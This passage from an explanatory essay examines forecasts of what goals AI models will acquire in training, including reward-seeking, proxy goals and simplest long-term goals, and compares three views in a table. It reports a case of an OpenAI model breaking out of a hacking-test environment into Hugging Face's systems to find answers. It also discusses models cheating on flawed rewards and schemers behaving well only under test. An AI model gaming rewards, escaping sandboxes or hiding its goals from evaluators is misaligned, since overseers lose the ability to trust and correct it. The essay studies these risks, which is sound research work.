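The forecast doesn't sort its hypotheses into goals about the model and goals about the world, so the column that does so is an interpretation. Proxies could be about the world, like a desire to make score counters go up, or about the model's own situation, like a desire to have power. Principles such as "never lie" are hard to place, since they are about the model's own conduct but not its reward or prospects. In the comments on an earlier version, *What goals will AIs have*, Kokotajlo wondered whether "traits" or "principles" would have been a better word than "goals".

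The percentages in each column add up to far more than 100% because several hypotheses can be true together. Each column's sum is the number of hypotheses that person expects to feature prominently, which is 2.6 for Kokotajlo and 2.5 for Larsen and Lifland. All three therefore expect a mix. They all put the chance of an if-else compromise at 80% or more, but they disagree about a weighted compromise, which Kokotajlo puts at 40%, Lifland at 80% and Larsen at 90%.

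The forecast gives reasons for and against each hypothesis. The written specification is prominent in training, but graders can reward a model for merely appearing to follow it. A capable model will understand what its developers intended, but hundreds of developers may intend different things, and their intentions affect training less directly than the specification does. Training may also instil some parts of the specification or the developers' intentions more reliably than others. For example, it may instil helpfulness more reliably than honesty, because graders can easily check whether a model finished a task but not whether it was honest.

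The forecast's argument for reward is much the same as Cotra's. But most people don't devote their lives to their own reinforcement, and a careful team should be able to use traps to expose a model that seeks reward. An agent might instead acquire a proxy goal. For example, one trained on thousands of video games might be distracted from office work by a score counter on the screen. The last hypothesis includes goals that a model reaches through moral reasoning, as well as Hubinger's idea that training produces whatever long-term goal is simplest. It covers most possible goals, but it's hard to explain why a model would form any particular one.

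The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since updated its forecasts of when AI will reach various levels of capability, but its posts up to October 2026 don't include a new forecast of AI's goals. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) repeats the scenario's question of whether a model trained to be honest is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things its evaluators can check. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation for governments, not a prediction.

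In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discussed a real case. During a hacking test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. Kokotajlo thought its goal was probably just to score highly, though he stressed that nobody knows what its goal really was. He said the incident was a worse example of misalignment than he had expected by then, and that alignment in general was going a bit worse than he had expected.

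The incident fits both a goal about the score and a drive to solve the task by any means. It seems less consistent with a model that cared mainly about staying in use, since attacking another company was likely to get the model into trouble. Kokotajlo expects later models to have longer-term goals, because developers will train them on longer tasks and ask them to pursue things like a company's annual profits.

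### What the three views predict

The three views make different predictions about how the mix of goals depends on training. In the table, narrow rewards come from a few similar tasks and varied rewards from many different ones. Flawed rewards depart from what the developers want. Some entries are inferences from a view's main argument, because its supporters haven't discussed every case.

| View | Narrow rewards | Varied rewards | Flawed rewards | Evidence against the view |
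|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal about reward is cheapest | A kludge with about one drive for each reward function | More reward-seeking, especially if some scoring is flawed | Reward-seeking or a kludge displaces the intended goals | After long training on varied tasks with flawed scoring, models ignore what they believe about their graders |
| Training builds drives about the task | Drives that fit those tasks, including accidental ones such as "go right" | Broader drives that are still about tasks | Particular habits of cheating | Ordinary training produces models that usually abandon the task to tamper with their reward |
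| Long-term goals about the world are simplest | Rough proxies, because the model needn't understand its training | A long-term goal, with good behaviour as a means to it | A long-term goal, with cheating where it helps the model stay in use | Capable models that understand their training still have only short-term goals, even when reliable tools examine them internally |

Evidence from models trained on narrow rewards can't do much to settle the disagreement, because all three views predict that such models will have some collection of drives or proxies. The first two views differ most in their predictions about models trained for a long time on varied tasks with flawed scoring. The third is harder to test because a capable schemer would behave well in tests too. Strong evidence would probably have to come from examining the network's internals.
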